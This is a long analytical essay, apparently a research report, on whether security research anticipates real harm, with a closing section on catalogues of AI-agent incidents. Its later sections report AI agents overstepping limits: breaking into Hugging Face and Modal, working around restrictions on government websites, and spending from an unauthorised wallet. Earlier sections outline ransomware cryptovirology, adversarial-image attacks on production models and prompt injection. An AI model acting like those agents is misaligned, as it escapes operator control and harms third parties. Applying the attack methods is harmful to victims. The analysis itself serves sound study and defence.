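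A proper comparison would start with a harm, such as business email compromise. Analysts would define it in advance, search the full text of papers in security, criminology and economics, and count the relevant papers year by year alongside reported losses. If the number of papers rose after losses did, researchers were following the harm, and if it rose first, they may have anticipated it. A single crime type could match by coincidence, so the study would need several. It would also have to account for changes in how harm is recorded, such as Verizon's decision to count pretexting separately.

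Without such work, critics can accuse the same literature of opposite faults. *Security policy audits* (2022) argues that researchers concentrate on technical questions and neglect how organisations behave. It holds that a company's use of multi-factor authentication, staff training and incident response plans matters as much as exploitable bugs in its software. Demir and colleagues think security research is too reactive and should put more effort into foresight. The first complaint fits the breach data reasonably well, since most of the breaches in Verizon's data did not begin with a software flaw. Publication counts alone cannot support the second, because they do not show which papers responded to an event.

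### Four explanations for a gap

If a careful comparison did find that researchers write little about something that does great damage, the gap could have several causes. Conferences may reward novelty and attacks more than work on familiar harms. Researchers may lack data on the harm, or existing defences may already prevent most of what attackers attempt. Researchers may also be working on harms that have not happened yet.

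#### Rewards for novelty and attacks

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, explains why attacks are easier to publish. An attack paper succeeds if its method breaks one system once. A defence paper has to persuade reviewers that the defence will hold against many attacks, including new ones designed to get around it, without making the system slow or useless. Any later attack can discredit the defence, but an attack still counts as a discovery after the flaw is fixed. Defence can also cost more. Showing that a chip leaks secrets takes a laboratory, but preventing the leak may require the manufacturer to redesign the chip.

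Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 overviews of AI security. Among the cited papers from security conferences, attacks outnumbered defences by about two to one. This pattern does not extend to computer security as a whole, where Walter and colleagues found more defensive than offensive work at all four leading academic conferences. The difference probably comes from the samples, since Zhang covers only AI and several of the overviews cover only one kind of attack. If security reviewers generally preferred attack papers, Walter and colleagues' result would be hard to explain.

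The evidence that novelty is rewarded is broader. Demir and colleagues found that authors increasingly put "new" and "novel" next to words such as "contribution" and "propose". In their statistical model, a paper on the fastest-growing topic can expect 17 more citations than one on the least fashionable, where the average paper has 100. This is a correlation, and the model explains only 24% of the variation in citations. They also argue that researchers were following money and media attention when blockchain papers surged around 2020, because blockchain never mattered much outside cryptocurrencies. But cryptocurrencies are a large exception because criminals can steal them, so blockchain is a less clear-cut example of wasted effort than they suggest.

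Sponsors appear to have limited influence over who speaks at security conferences. Black Hat has far more sponsors than any other conference in Walter and colleagues' data, but 85% of the organisations whose staff spoke there had never sponsored it, and 63% of its sponsors never had a speaker there.

Testing whether rewards cause a gap requires looking at the papers that conferences reject as well as those they accept. If authors submit plenty of sound work on payment fraud and reviewers reject it for lack of novelty, rewards are the problem. If nobody submits such work, there may be another cause, or authors may not write the papers because they expect rejection. Walter and colleagues raise the possibility of lowering the acceptance standard for neglected topics. If a conference tried this and received many more good submissions, that would suggest the old standard had been holding them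 back.

#### Lack of data

Researchers can study a processor by buying one, and they can download open-source software for free. Fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it crash, needs little else, and it produced 38% of the CVEs in Schloegel and colleagues' sample. To study payment fraud or ransomware, researchers need records from banks, police forces or companies that are embarrassed about what happened. To get around this obstacle, *Security policy audits* proposes studies of companies' security practices that do not depend on their cooperation.

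If these harms are understudied because researchers lack data, papers should appear soon after someone releases a good dataset, and researchers with private access to insurance claims or police files should already be publishing more on these harms than their colleagues. If a good dataset goes unused for years, the explanation is wrong. The effect of data access can be hard to separate from the effect of rewards. Fuzzing researchers, for example, have both easy access to material and a steady supply of CVEs to put in their papers.

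#### Defences that already work

A rarely used attack may deserve a lot of research if attackers would return to it as soon as defenders relaxed, a problem Katz and Livshits set out in their 2018 paper. They say that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a website to run in visitors' browsers, is much less common in practice than the daily stream of newly discovered flaws suggests, but they publish no count of such attacks to support this. Their explanation of what a low count could mean is more useful.

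Attackers may have dropped a method because the defence made it unprofitable, or because it stopped being profitable for some unrelated reason. Removing the defence would bring the attacks back in the first case and do no harm in the second. Katz and Livshits point out that the frequency of attacks is not always enough to tell which explanation is true, and that both may be true at once.

Counting blocked attempts as well as successful attacks would help show whether a defence is still stopping attacks. If attempts have stopped too, defenders could learn more by weakening the defence slightly and watching whether they resume. Katz and Livshits propose running each detection rule on only a sample of traffic, with a higher minimum sampling rate for more severe attacks, and restoring the rule if the attacks return. In their simulation with about 3,000 rules from Snort, a network intrusion detection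 system, false alarms fell by about 20%, but the system missed about 12% of the attacks it would otherwise have caught. Few hospitals would accept that trade for ransomware, though a company might for nuisance attacks.

Researchers can also easily declare a defence successful too early. Katz and Livshits gave credential theft as an example of an attack that was declining, partly because of two-factor authentication. Eight years later, credential abuse is still common in Verizon's data, so any decline did not make research on passwords redundant.

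#### Research ahead of need

Some papers address attacks that nobody can carry out yet. One of Demir and colleagues' topics is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. All of that work would look misplaced if judged by a count of current breaches. But a research group can defend almost any obscure topic by saying it addresses a future attack, so that claim needs a test.

The best test of anticipatory research is to ask researchers to write down in advance what would have to happen for a threat to become real, and roughly when. Others can then check whether those conditions came about and whether defenders used the early research. Older topics can be checked the same way, but only from a full list of the threats researchers once considered urgent. People forget the warnings that didn't come true, so judging by the famous successes would make anticipatory research look better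 than it is.

### When a gap is a mistake

Even a large gap with a known cause does not prove that researchers are working on the wrong things. A funder needs to know how much harm one more project would prevent, and that depends on more than the size of the problem. If a type of fraud costs victims $3 billion a year, a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reducing it by 1% has an expected saving of $30,000 a year. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of cutting a $100 million problem by 10% has an expected saving of $100,000. The second project is the better investment, although the problem it addresses causes only a thirtieth of the damage. Planners would struggle to estimate such chances, but ignoring them amounts to assuming they are the same for every subject.

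Defenders already have remedies for some large harms but do not apply them. Many organisations, for example, leave flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws unpatched. Another paper on finding flaws would not help them much, but a study of why they fail to install patches might. A planner who was told only that there is too little research on exploited flaws could fund the wrong kind of research.

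Others may also be doing this work without publishing it. Banks and email providers have strong reasons both to fight payment fraud and to hide their methods from fraudsters. Zhang similarly says that companies may have unpublished defences for their AI models. Publication counts therefore understate the effort spent protecting commercial systems, and they probably understate defence work more than attack work.

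The size of the gap also depends on how harm is measured. The same number of phishing papers could look too low beside the FBI's complaint counts and too high beside its loss figures. Walter and colleagues concede a related problem with their assumption that even coverage of a framework's categories is healthy. Specialisation also has advantages, and the categories were not designed to be equally important.

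A close match between the number of papers on each crime and the losses it causes would not prove much either, since researchers could write a hundred nearly identical papers on the costliest crime. To show that research priorities are mistaken, a critic would have to identify a serious harm for which defenders lack a workable remedy, a project with a reasonable chance of providing one, and researchers who could do that project but are working on something less useful.

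## Threats that researchers studied before anyone was harmed

Researchers who study attacks before anyone has carried them out hope to give defenders a few years to prepare. Computer security is old enough to offer some evidence on whether early notice helps defenders do so.

Lead time is the time between the first paper on a threat and the first known harm in the field. An early warning is a correct forecast of an attack, and it prevents harm only if people act on it during that time. An early defence is a remedy that people have in place by the time attackers arrive.

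The table gives the dates for five well-known threats as of December 2026.

| Threat | First paper | First known harm | Lead time | What the early work changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by encryption | 1996 | 2004, after a cruder attempt in 1989 | 8 years, or 17 to the first very large campaign | Little, apart from advice to keep backups |
| Quantum attacks on cryptography | 1994 | None known | 32 years so far | Replacement standards in 2024 |
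| Spectre, a processor side channel | 2018 | None known | Nearly 9 years so far | Changes to processors and cloud platforms |
| Adversarial examples against image classifiers | 2013 | None confirmed | 13 years so far | Thousands of papers, but no dependable defence |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | 2022 | Days | Fixes for single products, but no general defence |

### Extortion by encryption

In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (1996) described how modern ransomware works, years before criminals built it. They thought it better to investigate the harmful uses of cryptography "rather than to wait for such attacks to occur".

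Criminals had already tried a crude version. The AIDS Information Trojan of 1989 encrypted a victim's hard drive after 90 restarts and demanded a licence fee for the key. Another program, the One-Half virus, stored its key inside itself, so anyone who took the virus apart could undo the damage. Young and Yung showed how an attacker could remove this weakness with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt:

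1. The virus carries the attacker's public key. The private key stays with the attacker.
2. On each machine, the virus generates a random session key, encrypts the victim's files with it and overwrites the originals.
3. The virus encrypts the session key with the public key and displays the result, along with the attacker's contact details.
4. The victim sends the attacker the encrypted session key and a ransom. The attacker decrypts the session key and sends it back.

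Victims cannot get the private key by taking this virus apart, because the virus never contained it. A victim who pays also cannot unlock anyone else's data, since each machine has its own session key. Young and Yung built a working version for the Macintosh that took up less than 7 kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds.

Virus Bulletin's *File encryption blackmail scam returns* (2008) dates the first outbreaks of file-encrypting extortion to 2004. Security experts foiled the early ones, once by cracking a 660-bit key. In June 2008, Kaspersky Lab (2008) reported a new variant of the Gpcode virus. Its author had spent two years correcting earlier mistakes and had lengthened the key to 1,024 bits, which Kaspersky could not break. CryptoLocker, which used the same kind of key pair, appeared in about September 2013. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National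 Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, it had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014, and one estimate put the ransoms paid in its first two months at over $27 million.

The forecast was right about the method, but there is little sign that defenders acted on it. Young and Yung's best advice was to make frequent backups, since a victim with a recent copy has no reason to pay. Virus Bulletin was still publishing that advice in 2008, and CryptoLocker's income suggests that many people had not followed it. Walter and colleagues found that security conferences still include little about recovery.

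Young and Yung's other main proposal was to audit and control access to cryptographic tools, and they warned against building strong cryptography into operating systems. Software makers built it in anyway, because people need encryption for banking and private messages. Controls would probably not have stopped a determined attacker, since Young and Yung's own virus carried all the cryptographic code it needed.

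They also gave less thought to how criminals would collect the money. In their main description, the virus displays the attacker's phone number and the victim calls it, although they add that the two could communicate through a public bulletin board. CryptoLocker's operators accepted Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009. A 1996 list of what large-scale extortion still lacked might have included, near the top, an anonymous way to collect payments, and defenders could have watched for one to appear.

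### Quantum computers and the standards of 2024

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large enough quantum computer factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on those two problems being hard. Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer large enough to break that cryptography with Shor's method.

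Defenders have a reason to act before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break current encryption. A spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists, so people who need secrets kept for decades may already be losing them. Counts of breaches would not include these recordings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and issued its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's paper.

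These standards have since become useful for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematical principles. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

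If cryptographers had waited for a working quantum computer before designing replacements for existing cryptography, the internet might have had nothing finished to switch to. Shor's work gave people a reason to prepare an alternative to a few mathematical assumptions that almost everyone relied on, although he did not forecast this particular problem. Such an alternative helps no matter what causes those assumptions to fail.

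But a standard protects only those who have adopted it. More than two years after NIST issued its standards, Anthropic and OpenAI were still several years from their planned dates for finishing the move of their own systems. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, moving critical systems first. Many organisations have less money and expertise and will probably take longer.

The new schemes can also fail, as HAWK did. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.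 HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Nobody had to replace HAWK because it had not been deployed, so this early defence required about as little work as one can. It was possible because NIST's process invites people to attack candidates before anyone depends on them. The attack was also easy to confirm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the industry is already choosing replacements, provided AI does not undermine all the hard problems on which those replacements could rest.

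### Spectre

Spectre is the best-known recent example of a processor side channel, the largest topic in Demir and colleagues' survey of security papers. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker can make the processor read secret data after a wrong prediction, then work out the data one bit at a time by measuring how long later memory accesses take.

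Researchers disclosed Spectre on 3 January 2018, building on work on hidden channels between programs that goes back to 1973. VUSec, an academic research group in Amsterdam, says that after eight years of research the security community still doubts how serious such flaws are in practice. The attacker must share a physical processor with the victim, the techniques are difficult, and the data usually leaks slowly. To answer those doubts, VUSec combined two flaws first reported in January 2018 and showed that someone who rents a machine on Google Cloud could find and steal other customers' cryptographic keys within hours. VUSec demonstrated the attack but cites no real victim.

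The most useful field evidence comes from Cloudflare, a company that runs its customers' programs on shared servers. After an assessment in 2021, it introduced a defence that detects programs behaving like a Spectre attack and moves them into separate processes. Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, published in August 2026, describes how the company's researchers later got past this defence on the live system, using only their own test programs. They leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy, compared with 120 bits per hour in the earlier attack. At the new speed, stealing a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours.

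Cloudflare responded by improving the detector and adding barriers between customers' programs, some enforced by the processor. The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

That is only limited evidence that attackers were not using Spectre against Cloudflare, because Cloudflare's detector had missed the researchers' own attack. The detector isolated a program only after it had finished a run, and the researchers kept one run going for hours. Their network traffic also diluted the signal the detector was looking for. A skilled attacker could have escaped notice in the same way, although Cloudflare may also have searched other records.

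Spectre research clearly produced defences, but it is less clear that they prevented any harm. Katz and Livshits's question about rarely used attacks applies here, since attackers may never have wanted to use Spectre when stealing a password is much easier. Cloudflare can't reasonably switch off its protection to find out whether attackers would use Spectre.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. A classifier might label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, for example, even though a person sees no change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the academic study of such attacks on neural networks to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others. The usual method computes gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output, and then changes the pixels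 in the direction that most increases the model's error.

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning published over six years. Meanwhile, people who wanted to fool image classifiers were using simpler methods. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from two Chinese social media sites and found over 4,000 pornographic advertisements disguised to get past automatic filters. The advertisers had blurred the pictures, added visible noise or turned them grey, and 35.6% of the images evaded all four of the commercial and open-source filters that the researchers tried.

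Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that research had drifted away from practice. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

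They argue that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort, and that fooling one model may achieve nothing because a real filter usually combines several models with ordinary rules. Researchers tend to measure the effort behind an attack by how many times it queries the model, which leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Of 88 papers on the subject at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

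The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is stronger than their evidence, and they concede in their slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)". They examined phishing pages that the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed a gradient attack that made the detector confidently wrong. The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, who would rarely learn how someone had altered an image. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it does not add independent evidence.

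Claims of real attacks also need care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had called "real-world" and notes that academics carried out some of them, without malice, to show what was possible.

The argument about cost also depends on what attackers want, which can change. The advertisers in Yuan and colleagues' study did not mind if people noticed the blurring. But many people now ask AI models to check facts or compare products from a picture, and someone who wants to deceive them needs the picture to look normal. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes images altered so that people saw one thing and the model another. In one example, a model told a user that a drug known to cause birth defects was generally safe in pregnancy. The attacks worked on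 production models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with success rates between 22% and 100% in the tests that measured them.

Zhang and colleagues used standard methods from about a decade earlier, which they had tuned on freely available models without access to the ones they attacked. This makes the early research look more relevant than it did in 2022. But that research was poor preparation, because after thousands of papers Zhang and colleagues still describe the problem as largely unsolved. If criminals adopt the technique, they will have more than a decade of published attacks to draw on, while defenders will still lack a dependable remedy despite the long warning.

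### Prompt injection

Researchers had almost no time to study prompt injection before it caused harm. Willison named the attack in September 2022, after another programmer had posted examples of it. Within days, Twitter users were hijacking a bot that replied to posts about remote work and making it publish absurd statements. This harmed the company running the bot, mostly by embarrassing it.

The time between the first paper on a threat and the first harm seems to depend on what attackers still lack when the paper appears. Breaking current encryption with Shor's algorithm requires a more powerful quantum computer than anyone has built, and large-scale extortion required a safe way to collect payments. The people who hijacked the Twitter bot needed only an account and a sentence of plain English.

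More serious prompt injection attacks took longer to appear because the bots of 2022 had little worth stealing. That changed when operators gave AI agents access to email and files. When Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025, the general warning was more than two years old, yet Microsoft had still shipped a product with the weakness. In that case researchers found the flaw before any known attacker did, so the work on prompt injection led to a repair. But it has not produced a way to stop a model from treating an attacker's text as an instruction, and operators have since suffered worse harm than embarrassment.

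AI companies were also slow to set up ways for researchers to report such flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks explicitly. Prompt injection was within scope in 71% of cases, compared with 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. After comparing the policies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles, Piao and colleagues concluded that vendors' policies on reporting AI flaws may have lagged behind both academic research and real incidents.

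### Judging foresight in hindsight

These five threats are famous, so we cannot use them to estimate how often speculative research proves useful. If ransomware had never become a large criminal business, Young and Yung's paper would be one of many about viruses that nobody wrote. Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

Suppose researchers describe 200 kinds of attack, and criminals go on to use 10 of them. The speculative research was right 5% of the time, but if later writers discuss only those 10 attacks, it will seem to have been right every time. A 5% success rate could still be excellent value. If each line of research costs $1 million and an early defence saves $100 million whenever an attack occurs, spending $200 million saves $1 billion. But the value can depend as much on whether defenders use the research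 as on whether its forecasts are right. If they act on only one of the 10 correct warnings, the research saves $100 million, half of what it cost.

The share of published attack classes that nobody ever used is therefore worth knowing. The figures on exploited flaws do not measure it, because each CVE is a single flaw and one class of attack can cover thousands of them. Criminals might use nearly every class while ignoring most of the flaws in each.

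A fair sample would start from papers rather than known harms. Analysts could draw at random from all the papers that introduced an attack at the leading conferences between, say, 2000 and 2010, including those that hardly anyone cited. They would have to decide how broadly to define a class of attack before checking whether harm followed, because the definition can change the result. If the class is "extortion by computer", the harm came before Young and Yung's paper, but if it is "a virus that splits its private key among its victims", another idea from that paper, the harm may never have come.

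One group of people should record what each paper predicted and another should look up the outcome, because knowing the outcome affects how people interpret a vague forecast. Outcomes of "no known harm" should also be split into cases where investigators looked for the attack in places where it would have been visible and cases where nobody could have noticed it, as may be true of Spectre.

Recent papers also need separate treatment, because the threats they describe may not have had time to cause harm. An assessor in 2003 would have found no wave of encrypted extortion in the seven years since Young and Yung's warning, and might have called the work a waste. The right entry would have been "seven years without known harm so far". Statisticians developed methods for this kind of data for use in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. Those methods can estimate how long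 threats take to materialise without counting those that haven't yet materialised as failures.

Analysts would also need to sample serious harms and search for earlier papers that described them, because a sample of papers can show how many warnings came true but not how many serious harms were preceded by a warning. For each warning that came true, they could then check standards, software changes and purchasing records for evidence that any defender had acted on it before anyone was harmed.

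## Collecting and counting incidents with AI agents

When an AI agent deletes a database or pays the wrong person, its operator usually doesn't have to report it, so researchers have to compile records of such harm from what victims, journalists, courts, security firms and a few AI developers choose to publish. Their methods affect the results so much that two careful catalogues from 2026 differ on whether attackers or ordinary mistakes cause most of the harm.

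### Where the reports come from

The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* listing ranges from an unauthorized $31.43 purchase by an OpenAI agent to an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-linked group ran largely through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anyone can submit a report to the database, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident number.

Kumar and colleagues compiled the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which covers only agents and has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news. They included an event only if they could retrieve at least one source and quote a sentence that established that the event happened. For each event, they recorded who acted, how the event became known and whether a real party suffered harm.

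Wang and colleagues built a third catalogue, ROGUE-AI, to choose incidents for their experiments. It contains 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents did most of the searching, checking and labelling, and a person decided the cases the agents could not settle.

AI developers became a major source of incident reports in the summer of 2026. OpenAI set up a page for cases of misbehaving agents after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The page had 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A week earlier, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

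Developers can describe incidents with their AI agents in more detail than anyone else, because they have the activity logs and the model's written reasoning. But they choose which incidents to publish. Many of the published cases happened while a developer was training or testing a model, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents cause harm.

### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database links 34 reports to the espionage campaign and one to an agent that deleted a folder with 15 years of a family's photos. Counting reports would measure press interest, so cataloguers count events and have to decide where one event ends and the next begins.

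The database's editors have been inconsistent about whether to count a report of several events as one incident or several. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised the systems of real companies during security evaluations, and the editors recorded three incidents. They counted an earlier Anthropic report on extortion campaigns, job fraud by North Korean IT workers and ransomware sales as one. Either choice is defensible, but together they give three incidents of agents overstepping a test and one of criminal misuse, and the opposite choices would reverse those counts.

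In AIR, a malware campaign gets one record no matter how many people download the malware. Kumar and colleagues record a vulnerability and its later exploitation separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of harm.

OpenAI's figures also use two units, organisations notified and cases published. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. Three weeks later, it had published 19 cases. A single case can affect many organisations, so the gap between the two figures does not show that OpenAI withheld cases.

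The choice of unit can also change the date reported for an incident. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest of OpenAI's cases to October, while Forlini dates it to January. They probably differ because one case covers files that models uploaded in October and again in January.

The simplest remedy is to count events but record the numbers of victims, organisations and agent runs in separate fields, so that readers who prefer another unit can recount.

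### Merging duplicates and checking sources

Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate incidents. To find duplicates, they looked for pairs that shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, had the same vendor and date, or had similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 candidates, almost a fifth of the total, mostly because several people had written about the same event. The team kept a list of the merges so that others can check them. They also set aside 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a source.

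Merging reports is harder when a developer withholds names. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website in June 2026. In the same month, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. A cataloguer could not tell from Forlini's account whether these were one event or two.

Checking facts changes even more entries than merging does. Wang and colleagues compared each of their 253 reports with the most detailed source available, such as a company's investigation, a security advisory or the victim's account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. They could not confirm seven, and the sources contradicted the other two. One of these was a widely read story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show.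 The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Most of the 76 corrections would not change a count of incidents, but errors about harm can. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated record, describes unauthorised access and breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal. Yet the reasoning for its classification includes the statement that "no direct harm has occurred yet". Anyone counting harmful events from that field would have missed one of the most serious agent incidents of the year.

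A usable record keeps facts like these apart, as in this example based on Forlini's account of another OpenAI case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | During a test, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it |
| Operator | OpenAI |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol family |
| Date it happened | 26 June 2026 |
| Date the operator found out | September 2026 |
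| Date of publication | October 2026 |
| Attacker | None |
| Affected party | The wallet's owner, unnamed |
| Size of the loss | Unknown |
| Evidence | OpenAI's report, with extracts from the model's written reasoning |
| Exposure | Unknown |

Analysts have to keep "unknown" distinct from "none". In 390 of AIR's 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked, and a careless analyst could mistake this for evidence that there was no safeguard. AIR's field for the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records. Wang and colleagues add that reports seldom give the model's version, the operator's standing instructions or what the agent had read just before the harmful step.

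Only operators can fill most of these gaps. Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and operators should keep for investigators who ask, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. That division seems sensible because the logs may contain a customer's private messages.

### Two catalogues that disagree about attackers

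ROGUE-AI contains 72 eligible incidents that caused harm in the field. AIR's main population is the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these involved realised harm. The two catalogues contain similar numbers of harmful incidents, but the causes of those incidents are very different.

| | ROGUE-AI | AIR, main population |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with realised harm | 72 | 81 |
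| Attack or misuse | 10 (14%) | 44 (54%) |
| No attacker | 62 (86%) | 34 (42%) |
| Research or disclosure that harmed someone | not a separate group | 3 (4%) |

Much of the difference comes from how the catalogues treat criminals who run their own agents. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, because they study harmful decisions by agents. AIR's "in the wild" class includes misuse as well as attacks on other people's agents. The Chinese espionage campaign would count as an attack in AIR but not be eligible for ROGUE-AI's 72.

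The published numbers limit how much this can explain. Wang and colleagues excluded 45 verified incidents, some for other reasons, such as a fault in the vendor's own infrastructure. They also list 10 attack campaigns from threat reports separately from the 72. If all 55 had been harmful attacks, including them would give ROGUE-AI 65 attacks among 127 incidents, or 51%, still slightly below AIR's 54%. Since some of the 55 were probably not harmful attacks, there must be other causes.

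The catalogues also cover different dates. AIR starts in 2022 and stops on 5 September 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic published many of their cases. ROGUE-AI runs into October. Among ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents, including demonstrations, the number without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in January to October 2026, while the number with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. A catalogue that closes later will therefore contain a larger share of failures without an attacker.

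Even within AIR, the share of harmful incidents without an attacker depends on which systems count as agents. The registry also contains physical systems that act on their own, such as self-driving vehicles. Adding these to the main population raises the number of harmful incidents from 81 to 124. All 43 additions are failures without an attacker, so the share without an attacker rises from 42% to 62%.

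Labelling errors probably matter less. Wang and colleagues had another AI model relabel the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, and it agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66. Even if the original labels missed an attacker in the other six, 56 of the 72 incidents (78%) would still have none. Kumar and colleagues have no comparable test, because their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

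Both teams also have a stake in the result. Kumar and colleagues declare their employer's security business as a conflict of interest. Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard against ordinary hazards, and that safeguard looks more useful if attackers are rare. These interests are a reason to prefer findings that appear in both catalogues, though they don't show that either team distorted its numbers.

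Under either set of rules, at least two in five harmful incidents had no attacker. Anyone quoting the 86% figure should also state ROGUE-AI's exclusions. Those exclusions suit a planner who wants agents to be safe for honest operators, but they remove most of the incidents relevant to a planner who wants to stop criminals from using agents.

ROGUE-AI also reports that prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products but only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents in the field. ROGUE-AI's exclusions affect this finding much less, because the rule about malicious owners would not exclude cases where an attacker uses prompt injection to turn someone else's agent against its owner. Victims may not notice such attacks, though, and then no catalogue would include them.

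### How publishers shape the totals

In AIR's main population, 24% of records involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues tested how much this figure depends on who publishes. They grouped the records by the website that first supplied each one, then removed the largest groups.

| Records kept | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81 of 336 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
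| Without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |

The largest source, the independent security research site embracethered.com, supplied 75 records, none with a victim. If the site had published nothing, the share of harmful incidents would have been 31%, even with no change in how agents behaved. The ten largest sources together supplied about half of the records but only 14 of the 81 harmful ones.

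Both 24% and 40% describe the mix of harm and demonstrations in a collection. The 40% figure is not a corrected estimate, because the remaining sources depend just as much on who chose to publish. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states on its website that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

Selection bias can also create a convincing false pattern. In AIR's main population, 8% of the records on simple assistants involve realised harm, compared with 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these records do not show it, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Researchers and vendors supplied 76 of the 83 records on assistants, and nearly all of those were demonstrations or disclosed flaws without a victim. More than half of the records on fully autonomous agents describe attacks or failures in the field.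 Among the field records alone, harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases with assistants (86%) and 30 of 33 with autonomous agents (91%).

Rankings of companies have the same weakness. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of ROGUE-AI's incidents, OpenAI's in 50, Google's in 22 and Microsoft's in 11. Wang and colleagues suggest that the counts follow the size and openness of each company's user base, and the Anthropic and OpenAI totals include incidents from the companies' own evaluations. A funder or regulator who treated these counts as a safety ranking would give companies a reason to disclose less.

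### Why no catalogue gives a rate

The number of incidents in a catalogue depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share that someone notices and publishes

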